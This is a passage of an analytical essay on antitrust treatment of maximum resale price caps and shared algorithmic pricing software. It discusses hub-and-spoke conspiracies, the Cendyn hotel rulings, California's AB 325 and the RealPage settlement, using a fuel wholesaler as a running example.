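A supplier that cannot cap its dealers' prices can replace the dealers. Besides the *Kansas City Star* example, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission told the Supreme Court in 1997 about a publisher in the Ninth Circuit that had replaced its distributors with employees to control subscription prices. They also cited a dispute over the *New York Times* as an example of a supplier competing directly with its own dealers to hold down their prices. On the panel that Foley summarised, the economist Paul Grieco similarly said of minimum prices that manufacturers may move into retail where the law restricts their control of resale prices.

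In the example, a supplier that bought out its dealer would charge $60, the same as under the cap. Customers would gain nothing from the ban, and an independent business would disappear. A buyout can be worse than a cap if the dealer also sells a competing brand. Linnemer describes a 1991 result by Michael Salinger in which a merger between a retailer and one of its suppliers raises the prices of both brands. The merged firm earns more on its own brand, so it has a reason to raise the rival brand's price. A cap leaves the dealer independent and does not create that incentive.

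The court cases show that some suppliers reacted this way, but most of the cases involve newspapers, and they do not show how common the reaction was. A fuel wholesaler would not have to buy its stations, because it could convert them to commission sites. Its pricing agent would then set the pump price directly, so a ban on caps set by software could give the software more control.

### The argument against a new per se rule

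Courts reserve the per se rule for practices that almost always reduce competition and output, a standard that ICLE cited in its Atlantic City brief and the government cited in *Khan*. Judges learn to identify these practices by seeing them repeatedly, and they have seen very little algorithmic pricing. The Third Circuit's July 2026 ruling was only the second appellate decision on an alleged algorithmic pricing conspiracy, according to Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels* (2026). Neither case was about a supplier capping its dealers' prices.

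The Supreme Court once condemned a distribution practice too early. In *White Motor* (1963), it refused to ban exclusive dealer territories outright because it knew too little about why firms used them. Four years later it imposed such a ban in *Schwinn*, which it overruled in 1977. But in *Maricopa*, the 1982 case on doctors' fees, the Court held that it did not need experience with an industry before applying the per se rule to price-fixing there. The argument from inexperience is therefore stronger for one supplier's caps on its own dealers than for competitors' agreements to use the same agent.

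In his 1984 error-cost argument, Frank Easterbrook, later a federal judge, held that wrongly condemning a useful practice does more damage than wrongly allowing a harmful one. A bad precedent stops every firm from using the practice, as the ban on price caps did for 29 years, while an inflated price attracts competitors who undercut it.

Critics doubt that the argument applies to software. Fisher (2025) argues that algorithmic pricing should make antitrust lawyers rethink how much harm missed violations do. One reason to agree is that a competitor gains less from undercutting an inflated price if software matches the cut within minutes. Sethi (2026) adds in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* that algorithms ease the problems of proof and remedy that have made courts cautious. But easier proof could also support the 1997 standard, because it would make case-by-case review more reliable.

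ICLE also argues that broad liability would deter firms from using lawful software. Losing defendants in private antitrust suits pay triple damages, and small firms rely most on outside vendors because they cannot build their own tools. This is plausible for a small wholesaler that rents its pricing software, but ICLE does not estimate how many firms would give up such tools. It cites a survey of US manufacturers that linked greater use of data in decisions to a productivity gain of at least 3%, but this is weak evidence about pricing software or antitrust risk. A rule against caps would still let suppliers use software to recommend prices.

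ICLE's third argument is that competitors do not conspire merely by using the same tool. The Las Vegas plaintiffs said that 5,500 hotels in 110 countries used the software. ICLE reasons that if subscribing were enough to prove a conspiracy, a vendor could serve only one hotel in each market without legal risk, and gas stations that used the same spreadsheet formula would be at risk too. It adds that the hotels could reject any recommendation, and that a hotel given a high recommended rate has a strong incentive to charge less and fill its rooms.

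That point about undercutting also applies to caps. Price-fixing agreements tend to fail because members secretly charge less, and a true cap leaves dealers free to cut their prices. But ICLE's claim that the hotels' licences did not restrain prices does not apply to caps. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, the Las Vegas case, the Ninth Circuit ruled for the defendants partly because the licences did not require any particular rate, as Morgan Lewis' *Cornish-Adebiyi The Third Circuit Speaks on Pleading Standards* (2026) explains. A binding cap does restrain the dealer's price, so a supplier would still have to defend it under the rule of reason.

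### Hovenkamp's dividing line

Herbert Hovenkamp, co-author of a leading antitrust treatise that ICLE cites in its own briefs, disagrees with ICLE about shared software. In a 2026 essay, he wrote that a vendor that collects sellers' costs, prices and sales and sends back aggregated figures is running an information exchange, which is usually not illegal per se. If the vendor also gets each seller to commit to charging the price it recommends, he considers that a full hub-and-spoke price-fixing conspiracy, even if the sellers never speak to one another. He reasoned that the Sherman Act requires an agreement but does not specify who must make it.

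ICLE insists on proof that the competitors agreed among themselves, while Hovenkamp thinks it is enough that each has promised the same vendor to follow its prices. ICLE stressed how often the Las Vegas hotels overrode the software, but Hovenkamp stressed that they usually followed it without being required to. He called the Ninth Circuit's approach "quite wrong".

However, he does not think the law needs a new category for software. In *Cartel Management Services*, forthcoming in 2027, Hovenkamp and Thibault Schrepel argue that US and EU law already condemns intermediaries that coordinate competitors' prices. They would look at whether the intermediary does this through delegated pricing, default settings, monitoring or inducements to comply. In the essay, Hovenkamp adds that algorithmic collusion requires human participation, and that liability depends on what the people agreed to do.

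Hovenkamp does not discuss suppliers that cap their own dealers' prices. His vendor sells software to competing sellers and does not sell in their market, whereas a supplier has its own product to sell. A promise never to charge more than $60 is also different from a promise to charge $60. That distinction would be hard to maintain if the supplier punished dealers for charging less than the cap. After *Leegin*, one supplier's agreement with each dealer to charge a fixed price would still normally come under the rule of reason, but competing dealers who had each made that promise would look much more like the sellers in Hovenkamp's example.

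### Suppliers that gain from high prices

The main weakness of this case is that it assumes the supplier is independent and gains from low retail prices. Suppose two wholesalers compete in a town with the original demand, and their rivalry pushes the retail price close to the $20 cost. They then let a shared agent set their caps to maximise their joint profit, and it chooses $60. If every station charges the cap, customers pay about $40 more than before. The same $60 cap saved customers $20 when it restrained a local monopolist, so a court cannot tell from the size of the cap alone whether it helps or harms customers.

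A supplier with its own stations has mixed interests too. When a nearby dealer raises its price, some motorists switch to the supplier's station, so the supplier may prefer the dealer to charge more. It would then have little reason to set a low cap, but it could set a high one, which would do no direct harm unless dealers treated it as the going price. In its 1997 brief, the government also acknowledged two economic models in which caps raise consumer prices under restrictive conditions.

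Defenders can reply that the 1997 standard has never guaranteed protection for such arrangements, and that an agreement among competitors is still illegal per se. This reply is convincing when the supplier's contracts show its incentives, for instance when it charges a fixed wholesale price, owns no stations and runs its own agent.

The case for the 1997 standard is less convincing when the outcome depends on what a vendor programmed the agent to maximise. A plaintiff will often need the vendor's internal documents to prove that, and courts do not normally order a vendor to hand them over until the lawsuit has survived a motion to dismiss. ICLE wants courts to dismiss claims based only on shared software before the parties have to gather evidence, because doing so is expensive. That would spare lawful users the cost, but it could also end a lawsuit before anyone learned whether the agent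 was designed to keep prices low.

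## The case for treating shared pricing agents as price-fixing

Critics of the 1997 standard argue that competing sellers who knowingly let one agent set all their prices have already agreed on prices, so a court should not have to work out what the agent maximises. The agent takes in each seller's private figures and gives each one a price that it can expect the others to match, which cartels used to achieve through meetings. They would therefore have courts apply the per se rule, even if the agent belongs to a supplier and every written contract is vertical. Nearly all of this argument concerns vendors that sell software to hotels and landlords, so applying it to a supplier that caps its distributors' prices would be an extension.

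### A supplier with ten competing dealers

Suppose a fuel wholesaler supplies ten independent stations in one town, and its software sends all ten a maximum price of $3.30 a gallon. The wholesaler is the hub and the stations are the spokes, but no contract connects the stations to each other. Without that connection, called the rim, there are only ten separate vertical agreements.

The rim would exist if the stations shared an understanding that they would all charge the ceiling, even if they never met. The Third Circuit looks for a "conscious commitment to a common scheme", which a plaintiff can prove with circumstantial evidence. The economist Joseph Harrington (2026) gives an example of such evidence in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*. The hub tells each firm that its algorithm will produce prices above the competitive level, urges the firm to charge them,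 and makes clear that it is telling the others the same thing. Once there is a rim, the agreement is illegal per se even though the agreed figure is a ceiling, because *Maricopa* made horizontal agreements on maximum prices illegal per se.

Proving a rim from prices alone is difficult. Say each of ten stations pays $2.90 a gallon, sells 1,000 gallons a day at the $3.30 ceiling and earns $400. If one station cuts its price to $3.25 and doubles its sales, it earns $700. If the other nine match the cut, each station sells about 1,000 gallons again and earns $350. A station that stays at the ceiling gives up a quick gain, either because it trusts the others not to undercut it or, without any agreement, because it expects them to match a cut within the hour. Courts call matching prices like these parallel conduct, and they infer an agreement only if the plaintiff adds "plus factors", further facts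 that point to one, such as a motive to conspire or behaviour that would be irrational in a competitive market.

Suppliers acted as hubs long before software vendors did. Harrington notes that in many hub-and-spoke cartels a manufacturer is the hub and its retailers coordinate on the suggested retail price. He thinks a data company makes a better hub because it can adjust the price as demand changes, detect almost every departure from it using the prices clients send, and threaten to withdraw its service from a client that strays. A supplier with its own pricing agent would have these advantages and could also stop delivering the fuel. It would be a very effective hub if it wanted high retail prices, but a supplier with a fixed wholesale price normally doesn't want them.

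A supply relationship between competitors does not exempt their agreement on price from the per se rule. A federal court in New Jersey refused to dismiss claims that makers of fragrance ingredients had fixed prices. According to Law360's *Odor In The Court*, it held that the per se rule applied to the alleged conspiracy even though the companies also supplied one another. The Fifth Circuit reached the opposite result in its water-supply case, but the rulings are compatible because two firms can have both a vertical agreement about supply and a horizontal one about price. A plaintiff who wants the per se rule has to show the horizontal agreement.

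### The Atlantic City hotels

In September 2024, a trial judge dismissed a suit by hotel guests against Atlantic City's casino-hotels and the software vendor Cendyn. She found no rim, meaning no agreement among the hotels, partly because they had adopted the software at different times over fourteen years. She also thought the guests had not adequately alleged that the software pooled the hotels' data, and she noted that the hotels kept control of their rates. On 29 July 2026, the Third Circuit reversed, becoming the first federal appeals court to let a claim of algorithmic price-fixing survive a motion to dismiss, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026).

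The reversal depended heavily on the alleged pooling of data. The guests said each hotel knew its competitors were also supplying unpublished data, and that the software used all of it to recommend rates to each hotel several times a day. The trial judge had wanted more detail about how the algorithm did this. Judge Theodore McKee, writing for the appeals court, thought guests could not be expected to explain a vendor's proprietary software before they had a right to see the vendor's documents. That undercuts ICLE's argument that courts should dismiss such cases before the parties gather evidence. McKee also found the adoption dates unimportant, since the guests based their claim on what the hotels did from mid-2018, when all of them were using the software.

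Harrington doubts that data sharing is strong evidence of collusion. Plaintiffs often argue that a firm would hand over confidential data only if it knew its competitors were doing the same. He replies that a hotel may gain from better pricing whether or not its competitors sign up, and that a hotel that receives only a recommended rate almost certainly cannot work out anyone else's data from it. McKee was less worried about hotels seeing each other's figures than about each hotel benefiting from them through its own rate. Still, Harrington's point applies even more strongly to a fuel wholesaler, which already knows how much it delivers to each station and needs sales data to schedule its trucks.

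The hotels also argued that they could reject any rate. McKee answered that competitors fix a price when they agree on it, even if they do not always charge it. He conceded that the claim might well fail if the hotels had routinely departed from the recommended rates. But the guests alleged that the hotels usually followed them, citing the 90% acceptance rate and the obstacles to overriding the software.

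According to the guests' market data, the hotels' occupancy fell by 8% between 2017 and 2019 while their room revenue rose by about 22%, and in 2022 they rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. Casino-hotels had traditionally sold rooms cheaply to bring in gamblers, so an empty room costs them gambling revenue as well as the room rate. McKee reasoned that a hotel losing guests would normally cut its rates unless it knew that its competitors would not, and wrote that the court could "think of no other explanation".

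McKee's own footnote cites state reports showing that casinos' share of the industry's revenue fell from about 72% in 2017 to about 55% in 2019, while the share from rooms rose from 11% to 19%. That fits the alleged scheme, but it also fits hotels deciding separately that cheap rooms were no longer worth offering. One defendant, Hard Rock, does not fit the pattern. It opened in 2018, its rates showed no clear trend, and its occupancy mostly rose.

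McKee found plus factors of each kind that his court recognises. The hotels had a motive, because they had carried heavy debts since the 2008 recession and had few competitors. They had apparently acted against their own interests by not undercutting one another. He acknowledged that in a market with few sellers, these facts may show only that each seller expects the others to match a price cut. He thought casino-hotels were different because they had more to gain from filling rooms, but that also gives them more reason to match a competitor's price cut.

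The third kind of plus factor is evidence of a traditional conspiracy, and the guests had a better argument here. They alleged that Cendyn told the hotels that if they all adopted the software, each would get significantly higher prices than it could on its own. They quoted a former Cendyn executive who urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom". They also alleged that Cendyn led discussions with hotel managers about avoiding price wars. If the guests can prove this, they will have something close to Harrington's example. A plaintiff would have the same kind of evidence if a fuel wholesaler promised its ten stations an end to price wars.

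McKee agreed that ICLE's warning about gas stations using the same spreadsheet formula was valid, but said the guests had alleged much more. He said the hub, Rainmaker, combined the hotels' private data and returned it as rates that took effect automatically, and each hotel trusted its competitors not to undercut those rates. He ended with Maureen Ohlhausen's "a guy named Bob" test, which asks whether an algorithm's conduct would be acceptable if a person did it, and found an inference of collusion plausible.

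The ruling only allows the lawsuit to continue. McKee took the guests' allegations as true and expressly made no finding about how Cendyn's software works. He noted that the guests will face a higher burden at the next stage.

### The Las Vegas hotels

A year earlier, the Ninth Circuit had ruled for hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that used the same vendor's software, but Judge Carlos Bea's opinion in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025) decided a much narrower claim. The guests who sued did not allege that Cendyn pooled the hotels' confidential data or used one hotel's data to price another's rooms. On appeal, they also dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed among themselves to follow the software. They argued only that each hotel's licence with Cendyn restrained trade, that the licences together had raised room prices, and that a court had to weigh them under the rule of reason.

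Bea held that the licences did not restrain trade in the relevant market, hotel rooms on the Strip. They required the hotels to pay Cendyn and Cendyn to provide the software. He did not consider them vertical agreements in that market, because Cendyn supplied nothing that goes into providing a hotel room. He compared the company to a tax adviser, who may affect a hotel's profits without being part of its supply chain.

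Bea then asked whether the licences reduced the hotels' incentive or ability to compete. He reasoned that if several hotels bought the same research into what guests want, they would all be better informed but would still want to take guests from one another. Their ability to compete was not limited either, because no licence required a hotel to charge the recommended rate or kept it from using other software. Since he found no restraint on the sale of rooms, he did not go on to apply the rule of reason.

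He also limited the ruling, writing that the analysis might change if Cendyn had shared one hotel's confidential information with the others. Hotels that agreed with one another to follow optional advice could still be liable for price-fixing. He cited *Plymouth Dealers*, a 1960 case in which the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of a car dealers' association over a nonbinding price list because the dealers had agreed to use it as a starting point.

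The two appeals courts may both be right because the claims differed so much. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels*, call the conflict only potential but think it could lead to Supreme Court review. The Supreme Court declined to hear the Las Vegas case on 20 April 2026, three months before the Third Circuit ruled (Law360, *Richard Gibson, et al., Petitioners v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al*). A refusal to hear a case does not endorse the lower court's decision.

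The Las Vegas opinion also casts some doubt on the 90% figure. Bea noted that the guests there had taken it from Cendyn's website and marketing materials, and that the record did not show how often the hotels on the Strip used the recommended rates. The Atlantic City guests attributed the same figure to Cendyn. A vendor has a reason to advertise a high acceptance rate, so the hotels' own records may show a lower one.

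### Why a binding cap differs from advice

Bea's reasoning depends on the hotels' freedom to reject the software's advice, and a binding cap takes away part of that freedom. He distinguished the licences from the minimum resale prices in *Leegin*, which limited what a shop could charge for its goods. A price cap likewise limits what a dealer can charge. A wholesaler and a station also operate at different levels of distribution for the same fuel, so their agreement is vertical in the strict sense that Bea required. A supplier therefore could not use his decision to argue that its caps restrain nothing.

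This only requires a court to apply the rule of reason, which *Khan* already required for maximum resale prices. To get the per se rule, the plaintiff still has to show an agreement among the competitors themselves.

A cap also only stops stations from charging more than the ceiling. The station in the example can still cut its price to $3.25 and earn $700 instead of $400, so it has the same incentive to undercut the other stations. Under Bea's two questions, a true cap limits the dealer's ability to set its price but does not weaken its incentive to compete. The incentive would weaken if the wholesaler penalised stations for charging less than the ceiling.

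Another part of Bea's opinion could hurt plaintiffs who challenge caps. He relied on an earlier Ninth Circuit case involving the oil company Atlantic Richfield, in which the court refused to consider the combined effect of separate agreements because the plaintiffs had not alleged that each one affected competition on its own. If one wholesaler caps prices at two hundred stations, no single contract is likely to change prices across a city, even if all two hundred together do. Bea accepted that a group of purely vertical agreements may restrain trade unreasonably, but he did not say when a court may consider them together. A plaintiff could argue that caps, unlike Cendyn's licences, are vertical and fall into that category. The question is unsettled, and a wholesaler would certainly raise it.

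The hardest case for the existing rulings involves two wholesalers that license one vendor's software to set their caps. If each wholesaler can reject the vendor's figures, its licence resembles the Las Vegas hotels' licences. If the figures take effect at the pumps without review, each wholesaler has delegated a binding decision to a vendor that also works for its competitor. Bea left open whether a firm that independently delegates its pricing in this way restrains trade. He added that Cendyn and a hotel could not make a resale price agreement because neither sold the other's products. A wholesaler and its station can make one, so the caps would face scrutiny even if the licences did not.

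### What enforcers, advocates and trial judges have argued

The American Antitrust Institute (2025), a nonprofit that favours stronger enforcement, asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the Las Vegas case. It argued that Bea had treated agreements as possible causes of restraints, when the Supreme Court has said since 1918 that every agreement about trade is itself a restraint. On the Institute's account, the plaintiff must connect the agreement to harm. The Institute also rejected his view that a licence for pricing software is not vertical, arguing that pricing data is an input for most modern businesses. On its reading, the decision exempts shared pricing software from antitrust law regardless of the software's effect on prices.

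The charge that Bea created a blanket exemption goes too far, because he expressly left room for claims based on agreements among hotels, shared confidential data or binding delegation. The Institute's criticism of how he treated the alleged effects is stronger. The guests alleged that prices rose and occupancy fell after the hotels adopted the software, which the Institute regards as textbook evidence of harm. Bea saw hotels trying to maximise profit, which is lawful for a firm acting alone. Courts use the rule of reason to decide between such explanations, but Bea ended the case before anyone could apply it.

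The Institute wanted the Ninth Circuit to review the licences under the rule of reason at least, and did not ask it to condemn them automatically. Some of the best-known criticism of the Las Vegas decision therefore supports the case-by-case review that supporters of the 1997 standard also want.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have gone further in statements filed in private lawsuits, which Arnold & Porter describes. They argued that competitors who use an algorithm to set starting prices may be acting together even if their final prices differ. They also argued that a vendor's invitation to act collectively, followed by competitors signing up, can prove a violation without a direct agreement among the competitors. Mintz's *DOJ Reaffirms Stance on Algorithmic Price Fixing* (2025) reports that the Department repeated its position in March 2025, after the change of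 administration.

Whether the invitation theory applied to a supplier would depend on what the supplier had invited its dealers to do. Ten stations that accept a wholesaler's ceiling of $3.30 have agreed not to charge more than that, but they have not agreed to stop undercutting each other unless the wholesaler proposed that too.

In *Old Crime, New Code*, a May 2026 speech to antitrust lawyers, Daniel Glad, who leads the Justice Department's criminal antitrust enforcement, explained when the Department might bring criminal charges. He called the rim, the agreement among competitors in a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, "the hinge" on which these cases turn. He said that the per se rule, and with it criminal liability, applies when competitors understand that their sensitive data will help set each other's prices and take part on that basis. He thought this could also apply if the hub were a large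 language model, because liability would depend on what the people using it knew and did. He said he was not previewing a charging theory. The Department has settled a civil case against the rental-software company RealPage, but Hogan Lovells' *DOJ antitrust official lays out criminal enforcement playbook for algorithmic pricing cases* notes that the Department has yet to bring a criminal case involving a pricing algorithm.

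Glad's standard would cover too much if applied literally to a supplier. The ten stations may all know that the wholesaler's software uses their sales data to set everyone's ceilings. If that knowledge were enough, a supplier that used its dealers' data to keep prices down could be prosecuted for an arrangement that *Khan* put under the rule of reason. The standard makes more sense if it also requires the stations to have understood that the software would keep their prices up.

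Trial judges have disagreed about shared software in ways that show which facts matter most.

| Case | What the judge did | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| *RealPage* (Tennessee, 2023), apartment rents | Let the claim proceed under the rule of reason | No direct agreement among competitors and no complete delegation of pricing |
| *Yardi* (Washington state, 2024), apartment rents | Let the claim proceed under the per se rule | Competitors allegedly shared nonpublic information through a common software provider |
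| *Amadeus* (Illinois, 2026), hotel rooms | Dismissed the claim | No alleged agreement to coordinate prices, only sharing of aggregated and anonymised information |

The Institute also lists *MultiPlan*, a 2025 case about payments for out-of-network health care, among those in which the judge applied the per se rule. None of these cases involved a supplier capping its distributors' prices, but the Tennessee judge's reasoning in *RealPage* is useful for comparison. Under a cap, distributors delegate only the upper limit of their prices. If a pricing agent sets the pump price, they delegate the whole decision, which did not happen in *RealPage*. A supplier that moved from capping prices to setting them would therefore lose one of its better defences.

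### Why one supplier's dealers may need no rim

Defenders of the 1997 standard reply that when all the dealers sell one supplier's brand, their identical behaviour is not evidence of an agreement among them. Each station obeys the ceiling because its contract requires it and the wholesaler might otherwise stop its deliveries, and it would obey whatever the other nine did. Justice Harlan made a similar point in 1968, arguing that no dealer has a reason to want a cap on a competing dealer. In Atlantic City, by contrast, the hotels had no common owner or supplier of rooms, so the plaintiffs could ask why they had stopped competing.

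The reply explains why no station charges more than $3.30, but not why none charges less, which the contract allows. If all ten have room to cut their prices and are losing customers to other brands, obedience to the wholesaler cannot explain why they stay at $3.30. They may have an understanding, or each may hold its price because it expects the others to match a cut. A plaintiff would need evidence of the understanding, such as messages in which the wholesaler assured each station that the others would hold their prices.

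Harrington suggests an economic test that might help show whether a vendor's clients have an agreement. If they do, their prices should rise as a larger share of competitors adopts the software, and if they don't, their average prices should stay the same. The test would have to work differently for one wholesaler's dealers, because the wholesaler may have put all ten under the cap on the same day, leaving no change in adoption to measure.

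The reply is much weaker when two competing wholesalers share an agent. Neither supplies the other, so no contract between them explains why they would follow the same ceilings. If each let the agent set its caps on the understanding that the other would do the same, the wholesalers would form the rim, even if their stations had never heard of the arrangement. This is the critics' best argument for the per se rule, and the stations' vertical contracts would be no defence to it.

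## The case for specific rules on pricing software

Both existing tests are slow to apply to a pricing agent, because one requires proof of harm across a market and the other requires proof of an understanding among competitors. Supporters of specific rules want legislators or regulators to decide in advance which data a pricing agent may use and what it may do to sellers who ignore its prices. A court could then settle many cases by examining the software and the contracts, and suppliers would know what they may build.

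California passed a law on pricing software in 2025, Assembly Bill 325 (AB 325). That year the Justice Department also negotiated more detailed rules with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. AB 325 covers every industry, while the RealPage rules bind only that company. Neither contains a provision on maximum resale prices, so applying either to a supplier's price caps would mean extending it.

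### What AB 325 forbids

AB 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, added to the Cartwright Act, California's main antitrust statute. It applies to a "common pricing algorithm", which the enacted text defines as any methodology that two or more persons use and that "uses competitor data to recommend, align, stabilize, set, or otherwise influence a price" (GovBuddy, *AB 325*, 2025). The definition covers any technology, so a shared spreadsheet could qualify. It is not limited to competitors' private data, so it seems to include their publicly posted prices.

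The law forbids using or distributing one of these algorithms as part of a conspiracy that violates the Cartwright Act. It also forbids using or distributing one while coercing somebody else to "set or adopt a recommended price" for the same or similar products in California, though it does not define coercion. The law does not ban the algorithms outright.

The law does not label a violation of either its conspiracy ban or its coercion ban illegal per se. The conspiracy ban covers only agreements that already violate the Cartwright Act, so courts will presumably apply the same test, per se or rule of reason, as they would without the software. The coercion ban's wording, however, requires no proof of market power or harm to competition. Read literally, it works like a per se rule against forcing a price on someone, although a court could still require evidence of harm.

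AB 325 also makes it easier to start a lawsuit. A complaint must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, but need not allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. Federal courts also require plausibility, but some have dismissed complaints that did not answer an innocent explanation for competitors' matching prices. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), the lower threshold applies to Cartwright Act claims generally. So it could help a plaintiff who challenges a supplier's price caps even if the supplier uses no software.

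California lawmakers considered broader versions of the bill. An early draft, which LegiPlex (2025) reproduces, would have banned any pricing algorithm that used competitors' nonpublic data or had trained on it. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, another draft covered any process that used the same or similar data to set prices in a similar way, wherever the data came from. Bloomberg Government's *Algorithmic Pricing Restrictions Pass California Legislature* (2025) reports that the bill's author, Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, said she revised it so that it would not catch typical business practices.

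### A fuel wholesaler's ceilings under AB 325

Suppose the wholesaler with ten stations in one town calculates each ceiling from its own costs plus a fixed markup. The software uses no competitor data, so it is not a common pricing algorithm. Neither ban applies, even if the pumps reject prices above the ceiling and the wholesaler punishes stations for charging less. A plaintiff would have to rely on the older parts of the Cartwright Act or on the Sherman Act.

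Few agents are that simple. If the software uses sales at one station to set the ceiling at another across the road, the data come from a competitor of the second station. The definition does not specify whether "competitor" means a competitor of the station or of the wholesaler, so a court may disagree with a wholesaler that regards its dealers' sales figures as its own data.

Suppose the software also reads the prices on rival brands' signs. The rivals charge $3.25, so it caps one station's price at $3.20, although the owner would earn more at $3.30. Motorists pay ten cents less, so the owner would have little chance of winning under the rule of reason. Under AB 325, the owner could argue that the software uses competitor data, that both the wholesaler and its stations use the software, and that a pump that rejects $3.30 is coercion.

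The wholesaler could reply that it alone uses the software. *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, quotes a legislative analysis that supports this reply. The analysis describes the target as separate firms that share an algorithm and treats firms' own proprietary tools as unaffected. But the statute defines distribution to include giving someone access, and the wholesaler has connected ten independent businesses to its system. The wholesaler could also argue that a ceiling is not a recommended price, since the station may charge $3.15. That argument is good when a dealer has cut its price, but weaker when a dealer wanted to charge more and is held to the ceiling.

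The coercion ban could help a plaintiff much more when two wholesalers let one vendor set their price caps using both firms' private sales data. Both firms clearly use the algorithm, and it clearly uses competitor data. If each wholesaler forces the resulting prices on its stations, a plaintiff might win without proving that the wholesalers agreed on anything. The same provision might condemn both a $3.20 cap that saves motorists money and a shared cap designed to raise prices, because liability does not depend on whether the price rose or fell.

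California's fuel regulator, the Division of Petroleum Market Oversight, has not resolved these questions. Its letter to gasoline companies, *Assembly Bill 325, effective January 1, 2026* (November 2025), quotes the law's main provisions and warns that the law might affect their pricing practices, but does not discuss price caps or posted prices.

### The RealPage rules

The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and later added six landlords as defendants. It alleged that RealPage's software used landlords' private data to price their competitors' apartments and that some features pushed rents up. The parties proposed a settlement on 24 November 2025, and a federal judge in North Carolina approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing.

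The table lists the main design rules from the judgment in *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (Department of Justice, 2025) and their likely effect on a fuel supplier.

| Subject | What RealPage must do | Effect on a supplier's price caps |
|---|---|---|
| Private data at run time | Stop using competing landlords' private data to generate a price, with limited exceptions | One station's private sales could not affect a competing station's ceiling |
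| Private data in training | Use only competitors' data that are at least 12 months old and not from active leases | The agent could learn only from old sales data |
| Price cuts | Let landlords allow recommendations as far below the market range as above it | Stations would need freedom to charge less than the ceiling |
| Overrides | Never prohibit, discourage or impede the rejection of a price | A binding ceiling would become a recommendation |
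| Incentives | Offer no reward for accepting a price | The supplier could not give discounts to stations that obey |
| Checks | Accept a monitor for three years, with access to the code | The monitor could see how the agent calculates each ceiling |

The rule on price cuts responds to what the government called a "hard floor" and a "soft ceiling". The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains that RealPage's software allegedly would not recommend a rent below a floor based on competitors' rents, but could recommend one above the corresponding ceiling. RealPage must also stop artificially lowering the software's target for the number of apartments to lease, because a lower target can raise the recommended rent.

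Some of these limits make sense only for apartments. The Department chose 12 months partly because most leases run that long, and it limited the models to statewide effects because states tend to be larger than local rental markets. Fuel prices can change several times a day, so a competitor's private sales data might lose most of their value within weeks. The Department wrote that limits on private data need an "industry- and fact-specific analysis". Legislators who copied the 12-month rule into a general statute would be ignoring that advice.

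The judgment governs only RealPage's future conduct and lasts seven years, though the Department can end it after four. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court in Tennessee approved nearly $360 million in settlements for renters in October 2026. Several states are still pursuing their own claims and reject RealPage's argument that the federal settlement ended them, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Other regulators have also written rules for one company at a time, as Germany's competition authority did in its order against Amazon.

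### From vendors to users and data companies

In July 2026, the Justice Department proposed a settlement with Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 apartments and used RealPage's software. According to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), Willow Bridge may not use outside software that sets rents using competitors' private data. Its own pricing software may not pool private data from buildings with different owners, even if those owners are all its clients.

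That restriction is closer to a supplier's situation than anything in the RealPage judgment. A fuel wholesaler also collects private figures from independent businesses that compete with one another. If legislators extended the rule to suppliers, the wholesaler could no longer combine its stations' sales figures to estimate local demand. It would have to set each station's ceiling using only that station's records, the wholesaler's own costs and public information. The rule would make it harder for the wholesaler to coordinate its stations, but would also make useful caps less accurate.

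The government has challenged data sharing even where no software sets a price. Agri Stats, an Indiana company, collected confidential information from large meat processors and sent them detailed reports on prices, margins and inventories. The Department of Justice (2026) alleged that this raised the prices of chicken, pork and turkey and reduced output. In May 2026 the company agreed to a settlement, which then needed a judge's approval. According to Farm Policy News' *DOJ Reaches Settlement with Agri Stats Over Meat Price-Fixing* (2026), the company's president replied that the reports had helped chicken producers expand production and reduce costs.

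The case is relevant to a supplier that sends competing dealers reports on each other's margins along with their price ceilings. A rule limited to software that sets prices would not cover the reports. AB 325 might, because a "methodology" need not be software and only has to influence a price, but a plaintiff would still have to show a conspiracy or coercion.

In Congress, Senator Amy Klobuchar reintroduced the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act in January 2025. Much like the early California draft, it would ban pricing algorithms that use or were trained on competitors' nonpublic data. The bill had not become law when California acted. It has no separate rule for price caps, so it would not stop a supplier from using its own data to cap its dealers' prices.

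### Which caps each rule would catch

The table applies three possible rules to five ways a fuel wholesaler might use a pricing agent. In each case, the pumps reject any price above the ceiling.

| How the agent sets the ceiling | Likely effect on pump prices | Ban on competitors' private data | AB 325's coercion ban | Full right to override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wholesaler uses its own costs | Lower | Allows it | Allows it | Forbids it |
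| One wholesaler also uses rivals' posted prices | Lower | Allows it | May forbid it | Forbids it |
| One wholesaler uses its own costs and punishes stations that charge less | Higher | Allows it | Allows it | Forbids it |
| Two wholesalers pool private data through one vendor | Possibly higher | Forbids it | May forbid it | Forbids it |
| Two wholesalers use one vendor's fixed markup over the gasoline futures price | Possibly higher | Allows it | Allows it | Forbids it |

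A ban on using competitors' private data is the easiest of these rules to check. It stops the pooling arrangement without restricting an ordinary supplier. But it lets the wholesaler punish discounts, because doing so takes no data from anyone else. AB 325's coercion ban has the same gap because it too depends on competitor data. It may also forbid a cap that undercuts rivals' posted prices.

A full right to override would eliminate every binding cap, including the harmful ones. Suppliers would be in the same position as between 1968 and 1997, and customers of dealers with no nearby competitors would pay the double markup again.

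A narrower rule would let dealers charge less than the ceiling without any penalty or lost discount. It would allow the first two arrangements in the table and forbid the third. EU rules on maximum prices likewise depend on whether pressure or incentives turn a cap into a fixed price. Stopping two wholesalers from sharing a vendor would need a separate rule.

### Objections and replies

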